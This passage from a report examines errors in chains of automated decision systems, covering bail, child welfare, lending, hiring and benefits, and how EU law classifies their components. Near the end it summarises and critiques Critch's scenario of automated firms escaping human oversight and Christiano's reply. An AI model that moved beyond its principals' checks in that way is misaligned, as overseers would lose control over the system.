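Mⱼ is the share of the judge's released defendants who missed court or were rearrested. M_alg(Rⱼ) is the share who would have done so if the algorithm had released the same proportion of defendants, Rⱼ, starting with the lowest scores. If Mⱼ is higher than M_alg(Rⱼ), the judge predicts worse than the algorithm.

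The second term includes people whom the judges jailed, so the researchers had to estimate it. For all defendants below a given score, they compared the judges' release rates with the misconduct rates that followed, then extrapolated to a judge who released everyone. The estimate is fairly reliable because many judges released nearly all the low scorers. Without near-random assignment, the data would have been consistent with any share of judges from 0% to 98% doing worse than the algorithm.

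On average, the judges' discretion raised misconduct by 2.4 percentage points, or about 15%. About 90% of the judges did worse than the algorithm when they overrode it, and nearly 70% did no better than they would have by overriding it at random. The other 10% beat the algorithm on both accuracy and fairness.

The successful judges were no more experienced than the others and had similar politics and demographics, though they were much less likely to have worked in law enforcement. They overrode the algorithm about as often as the other judges did, and for defendants who looked similar on its inputs. A court therefore could not identify them by their override rates. They seem to have differed in how they used information outside the score. In a survey, they gave more weight to mental health, drug use and financial resources, while the less successful judges gave far more weight to demographic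 factors such as race.

The weaker judges also gave too much weight to an out-of-state address. After hearing a case in which another defendant had been arrested for a serious violent offence while on release, they became more likely to jail low-risk people, with no detectable improvement in results.

These judges usually decided from a written report, before a video hearing of less than five minutes at which they asked few questions, so the study is a poor test of what a judge could learn from a proper conversation. *Man and machine* (2026), a review of AI in judging, points out that 62 judges is a small sample. The estimates for individual judges are too imprecise to show which are in the top 10%. But overrides have had poor results elsewhere too. Angelova and colleagues cite Hoffman, Kahn and Li (2018), who found that managers who often overrode a hiring test ended up with worse hires.

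### Recent trials outside the courts

Evidence from child protection is more favourable to human judgement. *Better Together?* (Grimon and Mills, 2025) describes a randomised trial covering 4,681 reports of possible abuse or neglect in an American county. Teams of about five social workers decided which families to investigate. For a random set of families, the teams could consult or ignore a score from 1 to 20 that predicted whether the child would enter foster care within two years.

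Hospital admissions for injury fell by 21% among children whose teams had access to the score, although the teams investigated no more families overall. The teams shifted their investigations towards children whom hospital records later showed to be at greater risk of harm, rather than simply investigating the highest scorers. Notes of the discussions suggest that the score summarised a family's history and left the teams more time for recent changes and the current allegation. The gains were largest in complex cases.

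Using hospital records avoids the usual form of the selective-labels problem. An agency confirms abuse only in families it investigates, but a hospital records a child's injury whether or not anyone investigated the family. The sepsis study at four health systems does have the problem. Its definition of a case required staff to have ordered cultures and antibiotics, so a patient whose sepsis everyone missed was counted as not having it.

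The trial shows that a score can help social workers, but it did not directly test whether social workers improve on the score. For legal and practical reasons, no group of families had decisions made by the score alone. Grimon and Mills conclude that workers with the tool would have done better than the score alone, but this conclusion relies on estimates of what the score alone would have done.

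*Predictive Risk Scores in the Public Sector* (Baron, Ghosh and Lombardo, 2026) reports a different response in a similar trial with 4,752 referrals in Northampton County. Supervisors who saw the score placed more of the highest-risk children in foster care and gave them more services, and later reports of maltreatment fell. Some of that fall could be due to placement itself, if people are less likely to report a child who has already left home. The score helped in both trials, but it is not clear that staff have to depart from it to get the benefit.

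Child-protection workers often justify departing from an algorithm's score with something like the broken-leg argument. *How Do (Human) Child Welfare Workers Respond to Machine-Generated Risk Scores?* analysed transcripts of their discussions, in which they said that the algorithm relied too much on history and lacked context. That is a fair description of such tools, but the weaker bail judges could have given the same justification, so it does not show that a departure was right.

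Few experiments vary how much discretion people have. *Automated Assignment and Bureaucrat Productivity* (Ferreira and Cermeño León, 2026) reports one at Peru's environmental enforcement agency, where either managers or an algorithm assigned cases to analysts. Replacing the managers with the algorithm reduced the share of cases finished on time by 5 percentage points. This result may not apply to predicting what a stranger will do, because allocating work is a different task and managers may know their own staff unusually well.

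Lending is closer to the automated decision chains discussed here. *The Value of Man in AI + Man* (Chen, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment in which Costello, Down and Mehta (2020) gave half of a group of trade-credit lenders more freedom to depart from an automated recommendation. The extra freedom reduced credit risk, especially with private clients who had no social media accounts. The system presumably had less information about these clients.

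Chen and colleagues studied a Chinese lender to small businesses. Its model uses more than 20,000 variables to recommend whether to approve a loan and on what terms. A randomly assigned loan officer then meets the applicant online for about 30 minutes and makes the final decision. On loans approved in 2024, the officers' terms earned more on average than the model's would have, but the difference varied widely from loan to loan.

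Officers added more when their notes recorded things that are hard to put in a database, such as family support or the reason for a lawsuit. They added less when the borrower came from their home town, when they had fallen behind colleagues in approvals, and during the busiest hours. They did worse when they asked for figures that the model had already processed. In July 2024 the company began to judge officers on the quality of their loans as well as the number. After that, personal ties and pressure to approve did less damage, but fatigue and distrust of the model did more.

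The sample contains only approved loans, so the selective-labels problem remains for rejections. If an officer turned down a good borrower whom the model would have accepted, the data do not include the lost profit. The result is therefore better evidence about how officers adjust loans than about whether they should be able to refuse them.

Officers may also do better when they can see the model's reasons. *Keeping tabs on the algorithm* (ASU News, 2026) reports another lending experiment, in which some loan evaluators saw the main factors behind each recommendation. They did not disagree with the model much more often, but their overrides were more selective and effective because they could spot factors that did not fit together.

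### When an override adds information

People in these studies improved on a model when they had relevant information that it lacked. The weaker bail judges often used information that the algorithm lacked but that did not help predict the outcome, such as a defendant's race or a violent case they had heard the previous week, and this made their predictions worse. Reconsidering facts already in the score is also unlikely to help, since formulas are best at weighing a fixed set of inputs. But a person can still correct a false input, such as a misread payslip, because the original document provides information the model did not have.

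Useful information improves a decision only if the reviewer is free to use it honestly. The loan officers learned useful things from talking with borrowers, but approval targets and friendships from home could also sway their decisions. Automation bias, the tendency to follow the machine regardless, can also lead reviewers to disregard useful information.

The share of overrides that turn out to be right is a misleading measure of human judgement. Suppose the invented agency's clerk lifts 2,000 of the 6,500 suspensions and is right in 1,508 cases, or 75%. About 75% of all the suspended claimants are eligible, so a clerk who chose at random would do equally well. If the clerk checked the original payslips and was right 1,900 times out of 2,000, the agency would restore payment to 392 more eligible people while lifting the same number of suspensions. A stricter test would compare the clerk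 with the scorer's own ranking, by counting how many of the 2,000 lowest-scoring flagged claims were eligible. Angelova and colleagues made this comparison for judges.

The odds are much worse when the clerk stops payments that the scorer let through. Only 400 of the 93,500 unflagged claims are ineligible, or about 1 in 234. Suppose the clerk notices a warning sign that is 20 times as common among those 400 as among the rest. That is far stronger evidence than most hunches, yet about 92% of the people whose payments were stopped because of it would be entitled to the money. The agency could reasonably let the clerk lift a suspension on modest evidence but require something close to proof to impose one.

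## How errors combine and feed back along a chain

The earlier calculation for the invented agency assumed that every claim reached the risk scorer with correct inputs, so all 4,900 wrong flags came from the scorer. Mistakes by the document reader and the record matcher add to that number.

### The reader's and matcher's share of the harm

Suppose the scorer flags 60% of eligible claims that have a false income or somebody else's records, instead of the usual 5%. The effect on the agency's 98,000 eligible claims is as follows:

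1. The reader misreads 1% of them, or 980.
2. The scorer flags 588 of those. With the right income it would have flagged 49 anyway, so the reader adds 539 wrong flags.
3. The matcher links 0.5% of eligible claims, or 490, to the wrong person. The scorer flags 294 of those instead of about 25, so the matcher adds about 270.
4. If the two kinds of error are independent, about five claims have both, and steps 2 and 3 count them twice. Without the double counting, the two models add 806 wrong flags.

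The number of wrong flags rises from 4,900 to about 5,700. Only about 30 ineligible claims have a false input, so the number of correct flags stays close to 1,600. The share of flags that are correct therefore falls from 25% to 22%.

Claims with a false input make up 1.5% of eligible claims but receive 15% of the wrong flags. Halving the reader's error rate would prevent about 270 wrong suspensions a year. The agency could get the same benefit by cutting the scorer's 5% rate to about 4.7%, and either change might be the cheaper one.

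The result depends heavily on the 60% rate at which the scorer flags misread claims. The reader would add no flags if that rate were the normal 5%, and 931 if the scorer flagged every misread claim. The agency's developers can measure the rate by taking past claims known to be eligible, changing the incomes as a misreading would, and counting the extra flags.

### When errors fall on the same claims

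A blurred scan can hide both a name and an income, so the two models' errors may not be independent. If all 490 mismatched claims were also among the 980 misread ones, only 980 eligible claims would have a false input. This correlation would reduce the number of wrong flags the models add from 806 to 539, provided that two errors in a claim are no more likely than one to cause a wrong flag.

It can also concentrate the harm. Suppose 10,000 of the eligible claimants have handwritten payslips and all 980 misreadings are of those payslips. Leaving the matcher aside, the reader still adds 539 wrong flags and is 99% accurate overall. But it misreads almost 10% of the handwritten payslips, so the scorer wrongly flags 10.4% of these claimants, compared with 5% of everyone else.

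Correlation does the most damage when one model is supposed to catch another's mistakes. Suppose the agency buys a second document reader that is also wrong on 1% of claims. The chance that both are wrong on the same claim is

p² + ρp(1 − p),

where p is the error rate and ρ is the correlation between the two readers' errors. If the errors are independent, both readers fail on 10 of the 100,000 claims. If the correlation is 0.5, both fail on 505, and the second reader can catch only about half of the first one's mistakes.

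General-purpose language models, which many organisations now use for narrow tasks, tend to fail together even when they come from different suppliers. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, analysed the answers of more than 350 such models. In one set of multiple-choice questions, each with three wrong answers, two models that both got a question wrong picked the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with a third of the time for random picks. More accurate models had more similar errors, even when they came from different companies. Some wrong answers are more plausible than others, so even unrelated models would probably agree more often than chance. Still, the result is a reason to test both models on the same cases and compare their errors before relying on one to check the other.

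### Fair steps in an unfair chain

A chain can treat groups unequally even if every step in it passes a fairness test. Bower, Strauss and colleagues (2017), in *Fair Pipelines*, studied chains of two decisions, such as whom to interview and then whom to hire. They started from a common definition of fairness, under which qualified people in each group should have the same chance of success. For a qualified person in group g,

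P(hired | g) = P(interviewed | g) × P(hired | interviewed, g).

If both probabilities on the right are the same for every group, the result is too. Advantages also multiply, so if qualified members of one group are 10% more likely to pass each of the two steps, they are 21% more likely to be hired.

This works only if both steps use the same meaning of "qualified". Interviewers may care about whether someone can do the job, but whoever chooses the interviewees often has only a CV to go on. Suppose 100 able people from each of two groups apply. In group A, 90 have a polished CV. In group B, only 45 do, because nobody showed the others how to write one. The employer interviews 80% of those with a polished CV, whatever their group, and hires half of the able people it interviews.

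| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Able applicants | 100 | 100 |
| Able applicants with a polished CV | 90 | 45 |
| Interviewed | 72 | 36 |
| Hired | 36 | 18 |

An auditor who checked each step against its own standard would find no difference between the groups, yet able people in group A are twice as likely to get a job. The hiring step can only partly correct this, because 64 of the able people in group B never reach it. Bower and colleagues' result is theoretical and does not show how common such chains are, but it is a reason for auditors to measure every step against the final outcome.

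### Better parts and a worse result

Replacing a model with a more accurate one can also make a chain worse. One reason is that a downstream model may have learned to allow for the old model's mistakes. But Wu, Guo and colleagues (2021) showed in *Fixes That Fail* that the chain can get worse even after developers retrain every downstream model.

For example, suppose 100 claimants have undeclared jobs, and two models look for them. One uses bank statements and finds 60. The other uses tax records and finds 70. Both find 40 of the same people, so together they find 90. The supplier of the first model then rebuilds it to use tax records, and it now finds the same 70 people as the second. The chain therefore finds 20 fewer people, even though the first model finds 10 more than before. Retraining the scorer cannot recover the 20 lost cases, because no model upstream of it detects them any more.

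Wu and colleagues describe other ways this can happen. The errors of two upstream models may cancel out, so correcting only one model exposes the other's errors. An upstream model may also improve on cases that matter little downstream and get worse on those that matter a lot.

They found an example of the last kind in a vision system of the sort a self-driving car might use. One model estimated distances from a pair of camera images, and others used its output to detect cars and pedestrians. A new version of the distance model reduced the average error on its own test from 1.28 to 1.21. But after retraining, one car detector's score fell from 39.91 to 38.75 (higher is better). The new distance model was better at short distances but worse at long ones, where most of the cars were.

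The same change reduced one pedestrian detector's score from 34.42 to 27.64, even though the test covered only pedestrians within 20 metres, where the distance model had improved. The researchers suspected that noisy images of distant pedestrians were confusing the detector during training. When they trained it only on nearby pedestrians, the new distance model raised its score from 30.53 to 34.20.

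Better upstream models often help, as Wu and colleagues acknowledge, so an agency has no reason to refuse upgrades. But the agency cannot decide whether to install a new document reader from the supplier's test alone. It would need to run the same claims through the whole chain, once with the old reader and once with the new one, and compare who gets suspended.

That is difficult when different companies control different parts. *AI Safety Evaluations Need To Consider Cascading Effects* (Neumann and Singh, 2026) gives the hypothetical example of an employee who tells a workplace support chatbot that they feel overwhelmed. A database adds the person's recent messages about deadlines and late nights, an outside service classifies the case as a mental health crisis, and a language model writes a reply based on that classification. A passing complaint ends up as a formal report to the employer.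 Each supplier can see only its own component, and an auditor who tests the finished chatbot may see the bad outcome without being able to tell what caused it. The paper is an argument and contains no measurements. The next section discusses how far EU law requires anyone to assess the whole chain.

### One model and many employers

When many organisations use the same model, it can make the same mistake about a person at each of them. Researchers call this algorithmic monoculture, by analogy with fields of identical crops that one disease can destroy.

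The best evidence from real decisions comes from pymetrics, a company that screened job applicants using online games. *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (Bommasani, Bana and colleagues, 2026) uses the company's records of 4.2 million applications to 156 employers between 2018 and 2022. For each job, a model compared how the applicant played with how current employees played, and either recommended the applicant or did not. Employers usually rejected applicants the model did not recommend.

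Among people who applied for four jobs, 10% received no recommendation. Among the 522 people who applied for exactly ten, 4% received none, which is a small group. The models rejected 42% of applications on average. If each decision had been independent at that rate, the figures would have been about 3% and 0.02%. Bommasani and colleagues made a more careful comparison using each job's own rejection rate and also found more repeated rejection than chance would produce.

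This may be partly because applicants could take the games only once every 330 days. The company reused their results for later applications, so one bad session could count against them for most of a year. In a simulation covering 939 applicants and 495 of the company's models, every applicant received at least 52 recommendations. But few people can apply for hundreds of jobs. In a simulation of a more realistic search, applicants needed 25 applications to bring the risk of being rejected every time below 0.1%, compared with 10 if the decisions had been independent.

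Repeated rejection can be correct, because two accurate models will both turn down someone who cannot do the job. The researchers had no measure of how good the applicants were. They compared their results with an earlier experiment in which researchers sent 83,000 fictional applications to 108 large American companies. Rejections in that experiment followed the pattern expected from independent decisions, but its designers had made the CVs equally appealing, which removed most of the real differences that would lead employers to agree.

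The pymetrics data also show how pooling results can hide unequal treatment. American regulators look for jobs in which one group's selection rate is less than four-fifths of the most successful group's. Across all jobs combined, the models recommended 52.5% of Black applicants and 58.3% of White applicants, which passes this test. But 10.6% of the jobs failed it for Black applicants when each job was tested separately.

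Employers have since begun to screen CVs with language models. Kim and colleagues simulated 20 firms that each interviewed the top quarter of applicants. If the firms had ranked them at random, 0.3% of applicants would have received no interview. When each firm used a randomly chosen language model, about 20% received none.

*Monocultural Biases* (Bone, Stephany and del Rio-Chanona, 2026) tested ten newer models by asking them to choose between pairs of invented applicants. It compared each model's base version, which has only learned to predict text, with the finished version that companies release after further training. The base versions all excluded the same 5.6% of applicants, while the finished versions all excluded the same 17.3%. The finished models were better at choosing people for their skills, which probably explains much of their agreement. But they were 3.6% less likely to call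 back older applicants, and exclusion ranged from 12.2% to 21.7% across groups defined by race, sex and age. The study used only open models small enough to run on a single processor, so the strongest commercial models may behave differently.

Shared models can also benefit applicants. A firm with a vacancy will usually fill it, so if every firm prefers the same people, those people choose among several offers and the firms they turn down hire someone else. In Kim and colleagues' simulation of such a market, applicants who found jobs got ones they liked more when every firm used the same model. Applying widely also mattered less, which helps people with little time to apply. With random rankings, someone who made 30 applications was about seven times as likely to find work as someone who made one, but only about twice as likely under a shared model. But firms using one shared model were worse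 at hiring the best applicants. Firms were best at this when they used the newest models from different companies, which were more accurate than a random mixture but also more alike.

Whether a shared model harms applicants overall therefore depends on whether the number of places is fixed. A benefits agency, unlike an employer with jobs to fill, has no quota of claimants to pay. If several agencies used the same faulty matcher, no other claimant would gain from the payments it stopped.

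### Decisions that change the data

The errors described so far travel only downstream. In a feedback loop, a chain's decisions also change the data later used to train, feed or evaluate it.

Suppose the invented agency's inspectors make 1,000 visits a year across two districts, North and South. They find an unreported change in circumstances on 10% of visits in North and 11% in South. The agency divides the visits equally in the first year, then each year in proportion to the number of cases found in each district the year before.

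| Year | Visits in North | Visits in South | Cases found in North | Cases found in South |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 500 | 500 | 50 | 55 |
| 2 | 476 | 524 | 48 | 58 |
| 3 | 452 | 548 | 45 | 60 |
| 11 | 278 | 722 | 28 | 79 |
| 26 | 84 | 916 | 8 | 101 |

The ratio of South's visits to North's grows by 10% every year. The second year's split happens to match the real difference between the districts, but the agency then applies the same difference again every year. By year 26 its records contain 12 times as many cases from South as from North. A scorer trained on those records could treat an address in South as a serious warning sign.

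The agency would not see the problem in its performance figures, because the total number of cases found rises slightly, from 105 to 109. If the agency's only aim were to find as many cases as possible, and the rates never changed, it would even make sense to visit only South. But people in South would bear a burden far out of proportion to a difference of one percentage point, and the agency would be slow to notice if the rate in North went up.

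*Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing* (Ensign, Friedler and colleagues, 2017) proves a similar result for software that sends police to areas with many recorded crimes. Its model uses all past records instead of only the previous year's, so the allocation of patrols shifts more slowly, but with crime rates of 10% and 11% the software still ends up sending every patrol to the second area. When the two areas have the same crime rate, the long-run split depends on the initial records and on chance, and the software never detects that the rates are equal.

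Reports from the public weaken the loop, because people can report a crime whether or not police are nearby. Under Ensign and colleagues' formula, if these reports have a tenth of the weight in the data, the area with the 10% rate eventually gets 38% of patrols, rather than the 48% its share of crime would justify. If they have half the weight, it gets 46%. These figures assume that people in both areas are equally likely to report a crime, which may not be true.

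The invented agency could stop its own loop by comparing cases found per visit instead of total cases. It would then find rates of 10% and 11% every year, as long as it kept making enough visits in North to measure the rate there. DWP gets the same kind of information by sending staff a random sample of low-risk requests. Ensign and colleagues' remedy also changes the model's input data without changing the model.

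A prediction can also change the outcome it predicts. Juan Perdomo and colleagues named this "performative prediction" in 2020. Suppose a lender charges more to people with a higher predicted risk of default, and the higher payments push some of them into default. In one group, the default rate is 6% plus 0.4 times the predicted rate. The lender's first model, trained on data from when everyone paid the same, predicts 6%. The lender raises its prices based on that prediction, and 8.4% default. A model retrained on that result predicts 8.4%, and then 9.4% default. After a few more rounds, the prediction and the default rate both settle at 10%.

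At that point the model is exactly right and would pass an accuracy test, but the lender's own prices cause four of the ten percentage points. If each extra point of predicted risk caused more than one extra point of defaults, retraining would push the default rate up until something outside the loop stopped it, as exchanges do when they halt trading in a crash.

In medicine, this kind of loop can make a harmful model look better. *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* (van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues, 2023) describes a hypothetical hospital that wants to give radiotherapy to fewer patients with late-stage cancer. It builds a model to predict who will survive for six months and treats only those with good prospects. Patients with fast-growing tumours have worse prospects, so they lose the treatment, even though their tumours respond better to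 radiotherapy.

As an invented example, suppose half the patients have slow-growing tumours, and 70% of them survive for six months with or without treatment. Of those with fast-growing tumours, 50% survive with treatment and 30% without. Overall survival was 60% when the hospital treated everyone, but falls to 50% under the new policy. The model's AUC, the ranking measure used for the sepsis models, rises from 0.60 to 0.70 because the policy has widened the survival gap between the two groups.

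A model can also lose measured accuracy because it helps patients. If it directs an effective new treatment to high-risk patients, fewer of them have the bad outcome it predicted. A hospital that withdrew models whenever their accuracy dropped might withdraw a useful one. Van Amsterdam and colleagues prove their results for a simple case with two kinds of patient and a hospital that previously treated everyone or no one. Real hospitals are more complicated, but this case is enough to show that accuracy after deployment cannot establish whether a model helps. The hospital has to compare what happens to patients with and without the model.

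### A simulated clinic

*Cascade Amplification in Administrative AI Pipelines* quantifies the difference between a chain with a loop and one without. This April 2026 simulation follows 1,000 synthetic patients through a primary-care clinic that uses five AI tools, for scheduling, documentation, coding, billing and referrals. It uses an amplification factor to measure how errors combine. A factor of 1 means that the errors add up, and a higher factor means that their combined effect is worse than the sum of their separate effects.

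| Tools in the simulation | Amplification factor | Reported interval |
|---|---|---|
| Documentation and coding | 0.50 | 0.46 to 0.54 |
| All five, without a loop | 1.01 | 0.93 to 1.10 |
| All five, with referrals feeding back into scheduling | 2.25 | 2.03 to 2.49 |

The invented agency gives similar results for the rows without a loop. On its own, the reader adds 539 wrong flags and the matcher adds 270, for a sum of 809. Together they add 806 if their errors are independent (a factor of about 1) and 539 if their errors overlap completely (a factor of 0.67).

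The researchers conclude that regulators should "govern the loop, not the tool", which is more than synthetic data can support. They took some error rates from published studies, including a 28% error rate in triage, but the simulated clinic contains only the connections programmed into it. The intervals are narrow because the researchers ran the simulation 100 times. They show how much chance affects the result under the programmed rules, and would be just as narrow if those rules were wrong. To find out whether a loop doubles the harm in practice, researchers would have to measure how referrals affect scheduling in real clinics. The simulation is a good reason to look for loops, but regulators could not apply its estimate of 2.25 elsewhere.

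### Automated firms with nobody at fault

Andrew Critch, an AI safety researcher, applies the idea of harm without a faulty part to a whole economy in *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)* (2021). He imagines companies adopting software that can do most of a manager's job. Companies without it lose business, so they adopt it too. Automated firms begin to trade mainly with one another, too quickly for boards or regulators to keep up. Their goods are cheap and plentiful, which makes it hard to persuade a court that they are doing harm. Eventually they use up resources that people need to survive, such as farmland and drinking water. The software in this scenario is far more capable than a model that reads documents or scores risk.

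Critch tells several versions of the story. Companies automate managers first in one and engineers first in another, but the ending is the same because competition rewards whichever firm automates fastest. He concludes that fixing or shutting down individual systems might not be enough, and that people would also have to reduce the competitive pressure. In another of his stories, a faulty warning system starts a war between two countries. The war starts whether the system retaliates automatically or people make the decision, because the people act on the same false warning.

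Paul Christiano, another AI safety researcher, replied that the story seems to depend on faulty parts after all. He asked why an AI that really served its firm's shareholders would stop passing the proceeds on to them. He argued that an AI chief executive that could see disaster coming would tell the board and look for ways to cooperate with other firms. People already compete and trade while still pursuing what they want, and Christiano thinks the extra cost of looking after human interests would be too small to put a firm out of business.

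Critch answered that an AI can serve its owners more or less well, and that competition tends to make it serve them less well. A board that meets with its AI chief executive every week to check the AI's decisions will fall behind a board that does not, so it gives up the meetings, even though it wishes every other board would keep theirs. He agreed that this is a failure to bargain, and said that researchers should therefore work on helping firms and countries reach agreements that prevent it.

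So the disagreement is largely about whether competitors who can all see a shared danger will agree on limits. Neither side has data on fully automated economies. One admiring reader of the essay objected that Critch assumes firms always adopt the most efficient method, when large companies can stay inefficient for years and customers may object to automation. The studies of hiring and vision systems support the claim that a chain can do harm even when every model in it passes its own test, which is much more modest than Critch's claim. Christiano's objection is also weaker for chains of narrow models, because it depends on components that understand their owners' interests and can warn them, and a document reader can do neither.

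## Legal tests for which components count as part of the decision

Laws on automated decisions impose duties such as testing, documentation and human review when a decision seriously affects people. Each law therefore needs a test for when these duties also apply to a model that does not formally make the decision. If a claimant at the invented agency asked what had stopped their payment, an official could name the risk scorer, the rule that suspends every flagged claim, or the clerk who left the suspension in place. Few officials would think of the document reader, even if its misreading of a payslip had caused the flag.

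The first test under the EU's AI Act is what a system is for, while under EU data-protection law it is whether a machine took the decision. American rules mostly depend on how far the decision-maker relied on the machine's output. Because the tests differ, a component can fall under one law but not another.

### The AI Act's list and its exemptions

The EU's 2024 AI Act places heavy duties on the makers of "high-risk" systems. Data Protection Report's *Is my use case a high-risk AI system?* (2026) summarises them. The provider, usually the organisation that develops the system, must assess and reduce the system's risks, write detailed technical documentation, declare that the system conforms to the law and register it in an EU database. The deployer, the organisation that uses the system, has duties such as telling the people affected and assigning competent staff to oversee it.

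A system can be high-risk as a safety component of a product such as a lift or a medical device. Models in decision chains more often qualify through Annex III, which lists uses in eight areas. The list includes systems that public authorities use to evaluate a person's eligibility for essential benefits, or to grant, reduce, revoke or reclaim them. It also includes systems used for recruitment, for evaluating creditworthiness, and for risk assessment and pricing in life and health insurance. The list is exhaustive, so a model whose use is not on it is not high-risk under Annex III, however much it influences a decision.

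The high-risk list leaves some gaps. Its insurance entry does not clearly cover a private insurer's estimate of when a patient can leave a nursing home, because that estimate helps to settle a claim, not price a policy. In lending, a separate system that sets interest rates is not covered even if it uses a credit score, according to the European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026). The list does cover a single system that both assesses creditworthiness and sets the price.

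The act also applies only to AI systems, which it defines as machine-based systems that infer from their inputs how to generate outputs. Australia's income averaging was a fixed calculation, so it probably would not have qualified. The invented agency's rule that suspends payment on every flag probably would not qualify either.

Article 6(3) exempts a listed system that poses no significant risk of harm, "including by not materially influencing the outcome of decision making". Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a law firm's copy of the act with the changes of July 2026 marked, sets out four conditions, any one of which is enough:

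- The system performs a narrow procedural task.
- It improves the result of something a person has already finished.
- It detects patterns in past decisions, or departures from them, and its provider does not mean it to replace or influence a completed human assessment without proper human review.
- It performs a preparatory task for an assessment.

A system that profiles people cannot be exempt. Profiling means processing personal data automatically to evaluate something about a person, such as their health, reliability, economic situation or likely behaviour. The European Commission gives the example of a tool that looks for inconsistencies in a company's hiring decisions and also evaluates the recruiters who made them. The tool would otherwise meet the third condition, but it is not exempt because it profiles the recruiters.

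A provider whose system meets one condition may treat it as exempt even if some risk remains, with no further test of how much harm the system could do. The Commission does, however, want providers to read the conditions narrowly and with the phrase about material influence in mind. Article 7's criteria, which include how easily someone can reverse an outcome and how vulnerable the people affected are, are for adding new uses to the list, and a provider does not apply them when it classifies its own product.

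### The Commission's draft of May 2026

The EU AI Act required the European Commission to publish guidelines explaining Article 6 by February 2026. The Commission published a draft on 19 May, and the consultation closed in July. The guidelines will not be binding, because only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the act authoritatively. But *EU AI Act High-Risk Classification 2026*, a guide by the compliance company Secure Privacy, predicts that the national authorities that enforce the act will start from them. It also reports that the Commission has promised a final version by the end of 2026. The Commission had not adopted one by 20 November, according to Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026).

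The duties for systems on the Annex III list apply from 2 December 2027, according to the October 2026 update of European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025). The original date was 2 August 2026. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) attributes the need for changes partly to delays in preparing technical standards and setting up national authorities. A system already in service on the new date falls under the act only if its design is later changed significantly, but systems for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 regardless. A benefits agency could therefore run an unchanged chain until August 2030 without meeting these duties.

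Much of the draft explains what "narrow procedural task" means. The act's examples include turning unstructured data into structured data, sorting incoming documents into categories and detecting duplicates. The European Commission accepts a tool for visa files that scans documents, converts them to text and puts them in fixed folders. The same tool would lose the exemption if it labelled documents "useful" or "less useful", because that is a judgement about the evidence. Scoring or ranking the data also goes beyond a procedural task.

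The test for preparatory tasks is similar. A tool that shows a benefits official the relevant legal provisions can be exempt, but a chatbot that answers the official's legal questions about a particular applicant is high-risk. A chatbot that only looks up facts, such as the applicant's age, can be exempt if the official has to review those facts.

Some of these distinctions are hard to defend. The Commission considers a system that flags benefit applications for investigation high-risk because a flag can lead to further scrutiny, delay or suspension. Yet a system that detects incomplete forms and sends them back could count as procedural, even though it also delays payment if it returns a complete form by mistake.

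Adding a person does not change a system's classification. Human oversight is one of the duties that come with high-risk status, so a provider cannot use it to avoid that status. In the flagging example, the system is high-risk even though an official takes over every flagged application. DWP's advances model, which similarly refers requests to an employee, would presumably be high-risk too if Britain were in the EU. A person's role matters only as evidence of what the system does. For instance, a tool that summarises medical reports can be exempt if an official must review their relevant parts before deciding.

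The Commission treats several AI systems that work together as one system if their combined purpose or joint outputs "materially influence an individual decision". A part then loses any exemption it could have claimed on its own. This is meant to stop providers from avoiding the rules by splitting a high-risk system into harmless-looking pieces. Procedural and preparatory parts remain eligible for exemption only if they are "genuinely separable" and do not "structure or feed" outputs that materially influence how an official examines a case.

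### The reader, the matcher and the scorer

Suppose the invented agency is in an EU country and its three models all use machine learning. Under the draft, how two of them are classified depends on whether a reviewer assesses them alone or as part of the chain.

| Component | On its own | In the chain |
|---|---|---|
| Document reader | Probably exempt, because it turns documents into structured data | High-risk, because its income figure feeds the scorer |
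| Record matcher | Probably exempt, because linking records is preparatory | High-risk, because its matched records feed the scorer |
| Risk scorer | High-risk, with no exemption available because it profiles claimants | High-risk |
| Suspension rule | Not an AI system | Not an AI system, but it determines what a flag does |

The scorer is the easy case because it uses personal data to predict whether someone is entitled to a benefit and flags claims much as the system in the Commission's example does.

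The reader and the matcher closely fit the act's examples of harmless tasks, so each supplier could plausibly claim an exemption. But together they add about 800 wrong flags a year, and nobody checks the income or the link before a payment stops, so their combined influence is hard to call immaterial.

The reader would not be exempt even if its supplier argued that the product is separable because it sells the same software to banks and libraries. A separable part must also not feed an influential output, and the reader feeds the scorer. The agency would have a better case for exemption if a clerk compared every extracted income with the payslip before the claim went to the scorer. At two minutes a claim, this would take about 3,300 hours a year, roughly the work of two full-time clerks.

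The draft is not entirely consistent on this point. It exempts software that translates foreign-language benefit applications, on the ground that translation is unavoidable but not decisive, without requiring anyone to check the translation. Yet a mistranslated sentence about earnings could do as much damage as a misread payslip. Presumably the exemption applies when the translation goes to an official but not when it goes to a scorer. The final guidelines should make that clear.

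A matcher that only finds one person's entries in different databases probably does not profile anyone. An AI system that inferred from flight records that a claimant lived abroad would be different, because the European Commission lists a person's location and movements among the things that profiling evaluates. HMRC's check on Child Benefit drew this kind of inference, though it used a data match and took place in the UK, which is outside the EU.

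If the chain is treated as one system, it must also have a provider. This could be the agency itself, because an organisation that uses an existing AI system for a new, high-risk purpose takes on the provider's duties. The provider must define measures and thresholds in advance and test the system against them. It must also examine the data for bias, especially where outputs influence later inputs.

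A provider that buys components needs its suppliers' help to do this. Legal 500 reports that the July 2026 changes require written agreements with suppliers of models, tools and components. The changes also specify the information and technical access that an original provider must give to whoever takes over its role. A breach can lead to a fine of up to €15 million or 3% of turnover. These duties partly address the problem that each supplier can see only its own component, but they do not apply to a chain whose use is not on the list.

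### When a score is itself the decision

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's data-protection law, already applies and is not limited to AI. Article 22 gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if the decision has legal effects on them or affects them in a similarly significant way. Exceptions apply if the decision is necessary for a contract, a law authorises it or the person explicitly consents, and all require safeguards. The word "solely" seems to exclude any model whose output goes to a person who then decides.

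The Court of Justice narrowed that gap in December 2023 in case C-634/21. SCHUFA, a German credit agency, calculates the probability that a person will repay a debt. After a lender refused a loan, the applicant asked SCHUFA how it had arrived at the score. SCHUFA gave only a general explanation, citing trade secrecy, and argued that its customers made the decisions. The court held that producing the score was itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it in deciding whether to enter into, carry out or end a contract. According to the German court that had referred the case, a poor score almost always led banks to refuse a loan.

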